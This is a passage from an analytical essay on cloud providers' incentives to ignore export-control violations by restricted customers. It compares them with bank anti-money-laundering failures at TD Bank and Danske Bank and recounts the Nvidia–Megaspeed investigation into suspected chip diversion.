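pF > m + c/q.

A provider makes more money by not checking its customers if pF is less than m + c/q. Here pF is the expected penalty for serving a restricted customer, m is the profit from serving it, and c/q is the average cost of finding one, where c is the cost of each check and q is the share of customers who are restricted. If 2 percent of customers are restricted, the provider pays for 50 checks, on average, to find one.

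Suppose m is $50 million, c is $0.2 million, q is 2 percent and p is 10 percent. Then c/q is $10 million and m + c/q is $60 million. Since the government catches a tenth of violations, checking pays only if F exceeds ten times that sum, or $600 million.

Suppose a provider has 500 such customers, of whom 10 are restricted. If it checks none of them, it serves all 10, and the government catches it once on average. Checking all 500 would cost it $100 million, plus $500 million in lost profit from the 10 it would drop. Checking is therefore more profitable only if the single penalty exceeds $600 million.

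These figures are only illustrative, because nobody outside the providers has good estimates of m or c, and probably nobody knows q or p. A profit of $50 million implies a very large customer. A customer renting 760 H100s at $2 an hour each would bring in about $13 million of revenue a year. If the profit from that customer were $3 million and the other numbers stayed the same, F would have to exceed $130 million.

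In the main example, the required penalty is large mostly because of the profit the provider earns from the customer. Even if the check were free, the penalty F would have to exceed $500 million. Better software for searching ownership records would make providers' work easier but remove little of the temptation to look away.

The chance of detection, p, matters as much as the size of the penalty, F. F would have to exceed $1.2 billion if p were 5 percent, but only $120 million if p were 50 percent. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, although Congress increased its budget by 23 percent for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Morrison Foerster. Illegal rentals are also in one respect harder to find than smuggled chips, because an inspector who counts the chips in a data center will find them all in place even if a restricted company is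 using them from abroad.

### Changing the assumptions

A provider that finds a restricted customer can still keep it. Its expected profit from doing so is m − pF, which is positive whenever pF is less than m. In the example, that means any F below $500 million. If F is between $500 million and $600 million, the provider would drop a customer it knew to be restricted but would rather not find out.

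When F is below $500 million, a provider that cares only about profit would serve the customer whatever a check found. Checking and keeping everyone yields m − c − qpF, which is less than the profit from not checking by c, the cost of the check. Checking is even less profitable if it leaves proof of knowledge that increases the penalty. Many companies would refuse a customer they knew to be restricted because the law requires it, but they may still be slow to pay for checks that could force them to refuse one.

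Heavier penalties for knowing violations discourage a provider from keeping a customer after a check reveals a violation. They don't give it a reason to check unless the government can also punish willful blindness. If the government can prove willful blindness in only a quarter of the cases it discovers, and can impose no penalty in the rest, the chance of a penalty for a provider that doesn't check falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. F must then exceed $2.4 billion to give the provider a reason to check.

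Real checks also miss some restricted customers. If a check finds only a share s of them, and the provider is still liable for the rest, the condition becomes pF > m + c/(sq). F must then exceed $700 million if the check finds half of them and $1.5 billion if it finds a tenth.

A provider that checks its customers and keeps a record may instead escape a penalty for the restricted customers it misses, since nobody can show that it knew about them. It then loses only the profit from the customers it finds, and the condition becomes pF > sm + c/q. F has to exceed only $350 million if the check finds half the restricted customers, and only $100 million if it finds none.

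A provider could do best with a check that satisfies investigators but never catches a violator, because it would pay for the procedure and keep all its customers. A regulator would therefore have to test whether the checks work, since paperwork alone could not show whether the provider was policing its customers.

Checks can also lead a provider to refuse lawful customers by mistake. If an otherwise perfect check does this to 1 percent of them, the lost sales cost the provider an average of $0.49 million per customer checked, more than twice the cost of the check itself, and F must then exceed $845 million. Providers that complain about the burden of customer checks may be more concerned about these lost sales than the price of the checks.

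Assuming risk neutrality probably overstates the penalty needed to deter some companies and understates it for others. A cautious board might pay a good deal to avoid a small chance of losing $600 million. But a data center operator with only $100 million in assets cannot lose $600 million, and a $10 billion penalty would deter it no more than a $100 million one. Its expected loss from serving a restricted customer is at most $10 million, far short of the $60 million needed.

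Delay also weakens the penalty, because the provider receives its profit now and may not face a penalty for years. If the penalty comes five years later and the provider discounts future money at 10 percent a year, F must exceed about $966 million.

The calculation so far assumes that a provider loses the whole $50 million when it refuses a customer. If chips are scarce and a waiting lawful customer would bring in $45 million, the refusal costs only $5 million, and F has to exceed only $150 million. A provider with idle chips would still lose the full $50 million. The temptation to look away should therefore be greatest when providers have built more data centers than they can fill, and a regulator could reasonably look more closely at providers in that position.

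### What the formula omits

The formula treats a company as one decision-maker, but the people who bring in a customer rarely bear the cost if the customer turns out to be restricted. Companies often pay sales staff according to the revenue they generate. Suppose a saleswoman will earn 1 percent of a $150 million contract. If she mentions a doubt about the customer's owner, she risks losing her $1.5 million commission. If she stays silent and the government catches the violation five years later, the shareholders will pay most of the penalty, and she may work somewhere else by then.

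Compliance staff have different incentives, but they usually depend on their colleagues for information. The salesperson meets the customer, while the compliance officer may see only the form the salesperson fills in. Because BIS is willing to attribute employees' knowledge to their company, the company's directors have a reason to worry about this gap. They could pay salespeople their commission even when the compliance office refuses the customer, or take it back if the customer later turns out to be restricted.

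The provider's partners may also have an interest in the customer. A company building a data center abroad often depends on the host government for land, electricity and permits, and that government may want the data center to serve a local business with Chinese owners. An investor in the provider may also own part of the customer. If refusing the customer would put another $100 million of profit at risk, the provider stands to lose $150 million, and F must exceed $1.6 billion. A sales manager can raise this without suggesting that the company break the law.

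Competitors also make refusal less attractive. If a refused customer moves to a provider in a less regulated country, as Heim and Egan feared, the first provider loses the profit, the restricted company still gets its computing power, and the provider's managers can easily conclude that refusing was pointless. Competitors that skip the checks also have lower costs, though the difference may be small. In the example, checking reduces the average profit per customer from $50 million to $48.8 million (2.4 percent), before counting any penalties.

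Other consequences make compliance more attractive. Greenberg Traurig notes that a company that commits a serious violation can lose its export privileges or be placed on the Entity List. The firm adds that investors, lenders and large tenants increasingly expect data centers to document their compliance. A cloud provider that could not get new American chips would soon struggle to compete. One that handles sensitive government work could lose contracts worth far more than any single customer's business.

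These losses can be added to F. Suppose a provider expects $6 billion in future profit from government contracts and new chips, and being caught would give it a one-in-ten chance of losing all of that profit. The expected loss from being caught is $600 million, as much as the entire penalty in the example. This is a good reason to expect more care from a hyperscaler than from a small operator with no government business, provided the hyperscaler believes the government would actually withhold the contracts and chips.

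The government can also reward providers for checking, whether or not they find anyone. The license conditions for H200 sales to China make access to the chips depend partly on the buyer's checks of its own customers (Federal Register, 2026). In the example, a check costs the provider $1.2 million on average, counting $0.2 million for the work and a 2 percent chance of losing $50 million. If checking raised the expected value of the provider's future licenses by more than that, it would pay even without a penalty. A penalty has to be 500 times larger than such a reward because the provider pays it for only one in 500 of the customers it fails to check. But the government would have to be able to recognize a real check, or providers could earn the same reward with one that never finds anyone.

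## How banks police their customers, and where they failed

Since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks have had a legal duty to help detect money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds. They also earn fees and interest from the customers they watch. Banks have much more detailed legal duties than cloud providers, along with legal protection and regular inspections, yet some have still ignored signs of laundering for years.

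### From opening an account to reporting a customer

When a furniture importer in New Jersey opens a business account, the bank has to establish the company's name, address and taxpayer number. It must also identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company, and one person who controls it. And it has to find out what the account is for, so that it can later tell whether the transactions make sense. Regular payments to factories in Vietnam would fit a furniture importer, but cash deposits of $300,000 a week would not.

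The government has loosened the rules on identifying a company's owners. In March 2025 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners to a federal register. A bank therefore cannot use that register to check what the importer says about its owners. In February 2026 FinCEN also stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners every time it opens a new account, unless the bank has reason to doubt the earlier information.

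A large bank cannot have staff read every payment, so it checks payments with software, using rules called scenarios. One scenario might flag any business that deposits more than $50,000 in cash within five days. The software then produces an alert, and an analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a clearance sale. If the analyst finds none, the bank investigates further. Tellers and other staff can also start an investigation by reporting suspicious activity.

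If the bank still suspects a crime, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. It generally must file for transactions of $5,000 or more if it suspects money laundering or can name a suspect, and for other crimes involving $25,000 or more even without a suspect. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify anyone. The bank does not have to prove a crime, and the official manual for bank examiners calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". In October 2025 regulators confirmed that a bank need not record its reasons for deciding not to file, which saves paperwork but leaves examiners with less to check.

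The rule for cash is simpler. A bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000, even if it looks innocent, and must name the person who carried it out. The report is due within 15 days of the transaction.

Very few alerts lead to follow-up by law enforcement. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 17 large banks counted 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). Law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of those reports, or one for every 625 alerts. Banks may have filed some of the other reports unnecessarily, but a report can also become useful later, when another bank reports the same person.

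A national agency called a financial intelligence unit collects the reports, combines them and passes information to investigators. In the United States, this agency is FinCEN. One bank may see only that the importer deposits too much cash, while another sees a company with the same owner wiring money to Colombia. FinCEN can put the two reports together and ask its foreign counterparts for more information.

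### Protection, secrecy and inspection

A customer who loses a deal because of a bank's suspicions might want to sue. Federal law protects the bank and its employees from liability for reporting a possible crime and for not telling the customer about the report. Telling the customer about a suspicious activity report (SAR) is also a federal crime, because a launderer who knew about it could move the money or destroy evidence.

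The secrecy also lets a bank report a customer and keep earning money from the account. Only about 30 percent of the SARs in the survey were linked to an account closure. The police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so they can watch it.

Banks also have to run an anti-money-laundering program, with written procedures, a responsible officer, staff training, independent testing and ongoing checks on customers. A bank can break the law by running an inadequate program, so prosecutors do not always have to show that it knew about a particular launderer. Regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for national banks, examine these programs regularly and have examiners working on site at the largest banks.

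According to Gao and colleagues, the manual encourages examiners to judge how a bank makes its decisions about suspicious activity reports (SARs), not whether each decision was right. This is sensible when a bank files tens of thousands of SARs, but it gives the bank some reason to focus on having a process that looks good.

### TD Bank's frozen compliance budget

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program and to file inaccurate cash reports. The bank and its American parent company accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* as true. Prosecutors wrote it, but it draws on the bank's own emails and budgets.

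TD had been warned in 2013, when the OCC and FinCEN fined it $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million of suspicious transactions connected with a Ponzi scheme in Florida. Senior executives nevertheless enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm" in the following years, which required each department to keep its budget the same from year to year. The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, although its profits rose by about 26 percent. The executive in charge of this work worldwide admitted to a "historical underspend" in a 2019 email, but he and the head of the American program praised themselves in their performance reviews for staying within the flat budget.

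TD's monitoring software did not check domestic electronic transfers of the kind used for wages and bills, most checks, or transfers between TD accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it missed 92 percent of transactions by number and 74 percent by value, about 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. Most of these were presumably ordinary payments, so the $18.3 trillion is not an estimate of money laundering. FinCEN found that TD had willfully failed to report suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion, though under FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) the bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreements.

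Even where TD monitored payments, the checks could be nearly useless. TD offered customers Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, from 2017 but did not monitor it until 2020. It then added Zelle to two existing monitoring scenarios, which flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD did not let personal customers move more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so the scenarios could catch almost nothing. In 2021 executives told the OCC that the bank had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, which was accurate but misleading.

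TD also told the OCC in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing better monitoring of high-risk customers. It never introduced it.

Three money laundering networks moved more than $600 million through TD Bank. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, who moved about $474 million between 2018 and 2021, sometimes depositing more than $1 million in cash in a day into accounts in other people's names. Sze had tried many banks and used TD for most of his money because its procedures were by far the most permissive. He also gave TD employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

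Many employees understood what Sze was doing. When one asked how his network's purchases were not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Some sent internal reports to the compliance staff, who were far behind. Because of the backlog, the compliance staff told branches in 2020 to stop reporting certain familiar customers, including Sze's network, unless their behavior changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank was comfortable with the activity.

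TD eventually filed SARs on the network, but they left out Sze and about 30 percent of the suspicious activity. The bank also omitted him from 564 reports of cash transactions, worth about $413 million, even though he had often made the deposits in person.

A second network, which claimed to trade in jewelry and precious metals, moved about $123 million through the accounts of at least five shell companies. In 2011 TD had switched off a scenario for detecting large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust it and switch it back on, but did not do so until late 2022. The Department of Justice calculated that this scenario would have produced about 161 alerts on the network's main account. TD filed no SAR until the police contacted it.

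The third network moved about $39 million to Colombia by withdrawing it from cash machines there. Bank employees took bribes to open accounts and issue debit cards, sometimes more than 40 for one account. TD's analysts had noticed the general pattern in 2019 and recommended changes. Managers dropped the changes because they would require extra staff and affect the "customer experience". TD customers' withdrawals from Colombian cash machines rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

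Even after TD decided to drop a customer, closing the account took nearly four months on average. For much of this period, one employee handled thousands of requests a year. Customers whom TD had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion through their accounts before the bank closed them.

In the criminal case, TD was fined $1.43 billion and forfeited $452 million. FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.3 billion. After the agencies credited some payments against each other, the total came to $3.1 billion, including what TD owed the OCC and the Federal Reserve, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). TD also received five years of probation and had to accept outside monitors for up to four years. Under the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024), TD's American banks cannot grow beyond their size in September 2024.

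TD does not seem to have been especially eager for the launderers' business. Their fees were small for a bank of its size, and the Colombian network chose TD partly because it charged so little for foreign withdrawals. In the earlier calculation, the bank was mainly saving on c, the cost of checking, rather than protecting m, the profit from a bad customer. To find these few networks, it would have had to pay to monitor more than 10 million customers.

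### Danske Bank's most profitable customers

The profit from the customers mattered far more at Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark. Danske bought the Finnish bank Sampo in 2007 and with it acquired a small Estonian bank, which it turned into a branch. The branch had a separate department for customers who lived or had their business outside Estonia. Many were Russian, and others were companies registered in Britain or the British Virgin Islands whose real owners were hard to identify.

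Danske later hired the Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle to investigate. According to its *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018), the department had about 10,000 customers in total between 2007 and 2015, with 3,000 to 4,000 at any one time. These customers made up 2 to 4 percent of the branch's customers but brought in a growing share of its profit.

| Year | Non-resident customers' share of branch profit, before credit losses |
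|---|---|
| 2007 | 49% |
| 2009 | 50% |
| 2011 | 69% |
| 2012 | 94% |
| 2013 | 99% |
| 2014 | 95% |

(Including credit losses lowers the 2013 figure to 76 percent.) The branch's managers would have lost most of their business by giving up these customers. For headquarters in Copenhagen, the branch was small, with about 0.5 percent of the group's assets, but in 2013 it produced 2.1 percent of the group's profit before credit losses.

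About 200 billion euros passed through these customers' accounts in nine years. That total includes any legitimate payments, though news reports sometimes treat it as the amount laundered. Bruun & Hjejle's investigators examined about 6,200 of the riskiest customers and found the vast majority suspicious. They expected that a large part of the payments were suspicious too, but could not establish how much of the money came from crime. The branch had filed SARs on only 653 of the 10,000 customers.

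Danske had many chances to notice suspicious activity at its Estonian branch. In June 2007 Russia's central bank warned that the branch's customers were making transactions "of doubtful origin" worth billions of rubles a month. Estonian inspectors criticized the branch's customer checks that summer, but Danske told the Danish regulator that the inspectors had made no "material observations". The following year Danske decided that moving the branch onto the group's computer system would cost too much, so headquarters could not monitor the branch's payments directly. Many of the branch's customer records were also in Estonian or Russian.

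In 2013 a bank that handled the branch's dollar payments ended the relationship over concerns about money laundering. Danske then reviewed the business. Staff in its business banking division observed that "over-normal profit is usually a warning sign", and one executive suggested reducing the business. The chief executive called for "a middle ground". Bruun & Hjejle found no sign that the planned follow-up meeting took place.

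On December 27, 2013, an employee of Danske Bank's Estonian branch emailed four people at the bank, including a member of its executive board, under a heading that accused the branch of "knowingly dealing with criminals". Whistleblowers Blog's *A Whistleblower Exposed Money Laundering at Danske Bank’s Estonian Branch* identifies him as Howard Wilkinson, a British trader. He wrote that a customer had filed false accounts with the British companies register and that, after he raised this inside the branch, a colleague had helped the customer file new accounts, which were also false. He reported three more customers with similar problems in January and sent further warnings in March and April.

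Danske's internal auditors confirmed some of his allegations within weeks. A branch employee told three of the auditors that the bank did not identify certain owners because naming them could cause problems for the clients if the Russian authorities asked for information. This is a clear example of the "self-blinding" that BIS tells exporters to avoid.

Danske's response was slow and partial. A working group stopped the branch from opening accounts for new offshore customers, but the next week it allowed exceptions, partly because of "the competitive environment". The customers' own account managers prepared the files for a review of which customers could stay. Danske's compliance department decided it had no suspicion of money laundering to report. Bruun & Hjejle found no evidence that the bank told any regulator about the allegations at the time.

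The branch closed nearly all of the accounts only in the second half of 2015, after an extremely critical Estonian inspection and after its last partner for dollar payments had also withdrawn. These partners had much less to lose than the branch. Nvidia could put similar pressure on a data center that depends on its chips, although Nvidia also profits from the data center's growth.

Wilkinson's lawyer later said that Danske had made Wilkinson sign a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. In December 2022 the bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to defraud American banks and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. It had misled those banks about the branch's customers and controls.

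Bruun & Hjejle did other work for Danske and did not describe its investigation as fully independent. It concluded that the board, its chairman and the chief executive had not breached their legal duties to the bank, a finding that deserves some caution. Its account of the missed warnings is more persuasive because it embarrassed Danske. The bank has since acknowledged that many of these people "should never have been customers with us".

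Employee corruption explains part of what happened. Bruun & Hjejle's investigators found suspicious activity by 42 employees and agents. OCCRP's *Rinse, Profit, Repeat*, based on leaked emails, describes a small team at the branch that helped launder money through its own company. But the high profits help explain why their superiors, who apparently took no bribes, were so easily reassured.

### Whether profit changes what banks report

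Two scandals cannot show how common this behavior is, but Gao and colleagues looked for it across the United States. They began with a simple model of a bank that can choose to be strict or lax.

In the model, the bank's own monitoring identifies a criminal customer with probability s. A lax bank reports only the criminals it identifies, while a strict one also reports every customer it is unsure about. The regulator investigates everyone the bank reports. With probability a, it also investigates the whole bank and finds any criminals the bank did not report. The chance that a criminal at a lax bank gets caught is therefore

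s + (1 − s)a.

If s is 40 percent and a is 10 percent, this comes to 46 percent, whereas a strict bank's reports would catch every criminal. Criminals can learn which banks are lax by talking to each other or noticing how many questions staff ask, and they use those banks. Sze chose TD in much the same way.

A bank that is lax about policing its customers gains more of them but risks a fine. The gamble appeals most to a bank that earns little from its ordinary customers. Such a bank is worth little, and its owners can lose no more than that, even if a large fine bankrupts it.

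It might seem that lax banks would file fewer SARs, but this depends on how many criminals they attract. Suppose a strict bank has 100 criminal customers and reports them all, while a lax bank attracts 300 and reports 40 percent of them. The lax bank files 120 reports on criminals, 20 more than the strict one, and misses 180. (The strict bank would also report some innocent customers, which could reverse the comparison.)

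To see what happens in practice, Gao and colleagues used FinCEN's counts of money laundering SARs filed by banks in each county, and banks' financial records from 2013 to 2018. Because FinCEN does not publish which bank filed each report, they gave each county an average of the profits of the banks with branches there, weighted by each bank's share of local deposits. They then compared changes in reporting between counties in the same state and year, allowing for differences in income, house prices, crime and racial makeup.

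Counties where banks faced more competition had more SARs per person. According to the paper's introduction, a one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) increase in local banking concentration was associated with 11 to 16 percent fewer reports. The figure in its results section is 16 to 20 percentage points, so the exact size is hard to trust.

The effects of profit were much smaller. An increase of one standard deviation in banks' return on assets was associated with about 1.7 percent fewer reports. The same increase in either their interest margin or their ratio of capital to assets was associated with about 4 percent fewer.

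These correlations could mean that poor, high-crime counties have both more laundering and weaker banks. Gao and colleagues therefore looked at banks that received unexpected deposits from the shale gas boom. Counties far from the drilling produced fewer SARs if these banks had branches there, although the boom had presumably not changed their crime levels. The main results also held after the researchers accounted for SARs from casinos and money transfer businesses, which should reflect local crime but not local banks' finances.

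Higher SAR volumes predicted later money laundering violations, which one would not expect if struggling banks filed more reports only to protect themselves from regulators. The link between profit and reporting was also strongest in areas that the government had designated as centers of financial crime or drug trafficking, which fits the idea that lax banks attract criminals.

Nobody can count the crimes that banks fail to report, so Gao and colleagues estimated them with a statistical model. They found that more profitable banks were stricter, but this result depends on the model's assumptions about how criminals choose banks. The effect was also concentrated in the largest banks, which are the least likely to fail because of a fine. The researchers suggest that pressure to meet short-term earnings targets could have the same effect as the threat of bankruptcy. This is plausible, and TD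 held down its compliance budget while its profits were rising, but earnings pressure is a different mechanism from the threat of bankruptcy, which is central to their model.

I think the evidence is fairly good that a bank's finances affect its reporting, and weaker that criminals' choice of bank is the reason they do.

The number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) a bank files is a poor measure of how hard it tries to police its customers. In 2010 Danske's executive board asked why its Estonian branch accounted for 30 percent of SARs, and was told that the bank's standards were higher than its competitors'. A cloud provider that refuses many customers could likewise be unusually careful, or it could be attracting more customers who should be refused.

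### Banks and cloud providers compared

The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each difference on a cloud provider's conflict of interest, compared with a bank's.

| | Banks | Cloud providers | Effect on the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Payments, and the parties just before and after them | Exact computing use, but rarely its purpose | Milder |
| What breaks the law | An inadequate program, as well as particular violations | Mainly serving restricted companies knowingly without a license | Worse |
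| Whom they report to | FinCEN, whenever they suspect a crime | BIS, mostly through license applications | Worse |
| Legal protection for reporting | Broad | No equivalent | Worse |
| Secrecy | They must hide reports from the customer | No equivalent rule | Worse |
| On-site examiners | At the largest banks, with regular examinations of others | None | Worse |
| Number of firms | More than 4,000 insured banks in the United States | A few hyperscalers and many smaller firms | Mostly milder |
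| Size of a single customer | Usually small | Sometimes a large share of revenue | Worse, especially for small providers |

The crime behind laundered money usually happens outside the bank. Bruun & Hjejle point out that in a long chain of payments, a bank may see only who paid its customer and whom its customer paid, so even a diligent bank can rarely prove that the money came from crime. A cloud provider that rents 800 H100s to a restricted company has most of the evidence in its own records, and lacks only proof of who really owns the customer.

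A cloud provider also has far fewer customers to investigate than TD did. TD would have needed software to screen billions of payments, but a provider can list everyone who rents more than a few hundred chips and have someone look into each of them. TD's managers argued that proper checks cost too much. A provider would have trouble making that argument, except about customers who split their work among many accounts.

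The government can punish a bank for failing to check its customers, as it did when TD pleaded guilty to running an inadequate anti-money-laundering program. A similar duty for cloud providers to check their customers would remove much of the advantage that section 744.24 gives to providers that never do.

Reporting also costs a bank less than refusing a customer costs a cloud provider. In the earlier example, a provider that turned away a restricted company lost $50 million in profit. A bank in a similar position could file a SAR, keep the account and lose nothing, at least for a while. Cloud providers might be more willing to report customers if they could keep them too, but the restricted company would go on using the chips while the government decided what to do. Investigators can sometimes freeze or recover laundered money, but nobody can take back a model that the customer has finished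 training and downloaded. A system of secret reports would therefore need the government to decide much faster than banks are used to.

A cloud provider that reports a customer also takes a legal risk that a bank does not. The customer might sue if the suspicion was wrong, and the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits which customer records a provider can volunteer to the government. Providers can reduce this risk by having customers consent to disclosure in their contracts, but any risk that remains adds to the financial reason they already have not to report.

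Examiners did not prevent the failures at TD, but they documented the bank's weaknesses from 2013 onward, which later made it difficult for TD to claim ignorance. BIS has no comparable record for cloud providers.

There are few hyperscalers, so BIS could examine each one closely with a staff too small to cover 4,000 banks. Stricter enforcement might reduce the number of providers further. *Weight of Compliance* (2026) presents evidence that tougher anti-money-laundering enforcement raised costs most for small American banks, which shrank in the counties most exposed to laundering while large banks expanded. If the same happened in cloud computing, more chips would end up with companies that have more to lose from a scandal, though customers would have less choice.

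The size of individual customers is probably the most troubling difference. A hyperscaler could lose a $50 million customer with little effect, but smaller providers can depend heavily on one contract. In 2024, for example, Microsoft supplied 62 percent of the revenue of CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips. Microsoft is not a restricted company, but a small operator in Malaysia could depend just as heavily on a customer whose owners it has never managed to identify. Its managers would be in much the same position as those at Danske's Estonian branch, where asking who the customers were risked nearly all of the profit.

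## What chip sellers and cloud providers have done

Megaspeed, a data-center company registered in Singapore, reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US investigators suspect that some of them went on to China. Nvidia had to judge a customer that was earning it a great deal of money. Two governments and several congressional committees have since published parts of the story, so an unusual amount is known about Megaspeed, but nobody has publicly shown that its chips reached China.

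### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. At roughly $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, that would be about 120,000 chips. Stanciuc's *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (2026) says Reuters later found $13.3 billion in Nvidia hardware deals in Megaspeed's records. The figures may differ because a deal can be a resale or an unfilled order.

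Nvidia did not depend on Megaspeed's money. Its revenue was $130.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so Megaspeed was never as important to Nvidia as the non-resident customers were to Danske's Estonian branch. Nvidia's best chips were also scarce, so it could probably have refused Megaspeed and sold most of those chips to other buyers.

Whether the sales were legal depends largely on who owned Megaspeed and what Nvidia knew. Nvidia needed a license if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed's ownership. He called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government (swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025) reprints his press release). If Megaspeed really had separated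 from 7Road, Nvidia would have broken the law only by knowingly selling it chips that would go on to China or another prohibited user.

Responding to a New York Times report that same month, Nvidia said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, that Nvidia staff had visited several of Megaspeed's sites, and that the chips were where they should be. Such visits are good evidence against smuggling if the staff counted the chips carefully, but not against remote use. A year later, the US government disclosed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. This seems inconsistent with Nvidia's statement, but Nvidia could have stopped selling as a precaution while still believing that nothing was wrong.

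The official record comes mainly from a joint statement that the Department of Justice (2026) issued with the Commerce Department, and from *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Unnamed officials gave The New York Times other details, which Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave more details in answers to lawmakers, which EconoTimes reports in *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*.

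| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry after noticing suspicious activity | US departments |
| Late 2024 | US authorities ask for records related to Megaspeed | Nvidia's general counsel |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs open their own investigation | Singapore |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales | US departments |
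| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS inspects Megaspeed and interviews its chief executive | US departments |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails the investigators | Unnamed officials |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed officials |
| By November 2026 | The Justice Department leads a criminal investigation | US departments |
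| November 12, 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive resigns | Press reports |
| November 17, 2026 | The two departments publish their joint statement | US departments |
| November 23, 2026 | Nvidia reinstates its chief executive; hours later, BIS announces that it is adding Megaspeed to the Entity List | Press reports; BIS |

The late-2024 request may have given Nvidia a warning about six months before it stopped selling. Teter did not identify the authority that made the request. A government inquiry about a customer looks like a red flag, but it does not prohibit further sales, and investigators sometimes prefer that a company carry on as normal to avoid alerting the suspect. Nobody has published how many chips Megaspeed bought during those months.

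Nvidia banned Megaspeed within weeks of the broader request in May. The two departments give only the month of the decision, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the BIS inspection on June 24. EconoTimes mentions questions about whether the ban also covered Megaspeed's affiliates. This matters because a seller that blocks one company can still supply the same people through another.

### How the government handled the inquiry

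Teter's email in August 2025 alarmed the BIS agents on the case. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the email to Kessler. A Commerce official told The New York Times that Kessler replied within hours and told them to follow the rules strictly in handling the case.

Companies often talk to investigators about cases that involve them, but according to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), Nvidia's email alarmed the agents because Teter had invoked their superior. Some officials thought that Kessler's contact with Nvidia broke procedure and might taint the evidence. They also said that the case moved to the Justice Department to protect it, which is a less sinister explanation than the headline suggests.

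The Commerce Department said it had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. In their joint statement, the Commerce and Justice Departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but they did not identify the errors or mention the email. They wrote only that the Justice Department took the lead after the June inspection. This is consistent with the unnamed officials' account but does not confirm it.

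An anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia prompted Singapore's own investigation, as The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025) reported at the time. Singapore learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the BIS inspection, after the two countries had been investigating the company separately for about four months.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it punishes people who lie about where goods are going. Its police needed foreign records to find out whether servers supplied by Supermicro, an American company, had left Malaysia. They asked Supermicro and got "limited cooperation". They then asked US authorities for help in July 2025 and several more times from September, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs wrote in November 2026 that it had still received little. The United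 States was relying on companies abroad to enforce its rules, yet it apparently did little to help Singapore's police get information from a company in California.

In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed an offense connected with the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, so they issued her a warning and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

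BIS took 17 months after its inspection to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. During that time, Nvidia's "no sell" list did not bind any other supplier. Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since June 2025, so a wish to avoid alerting a suspect does little to explain the delay after that date. The listing came about two weeks after the affair became a public scandal. Whether the delay is a sign of regulatory capture depends partly on conversations that have not been made public.

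BIS added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List and gave "7Road International" as an alias of two of them (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not allege that any had occurred. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, reportedly belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to defend itself.

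Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it takes export controls "extremely seriously", has cooperated with US authorities and has hired an American law firm to count all its chips. It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

### The chief executive's conflict of interest

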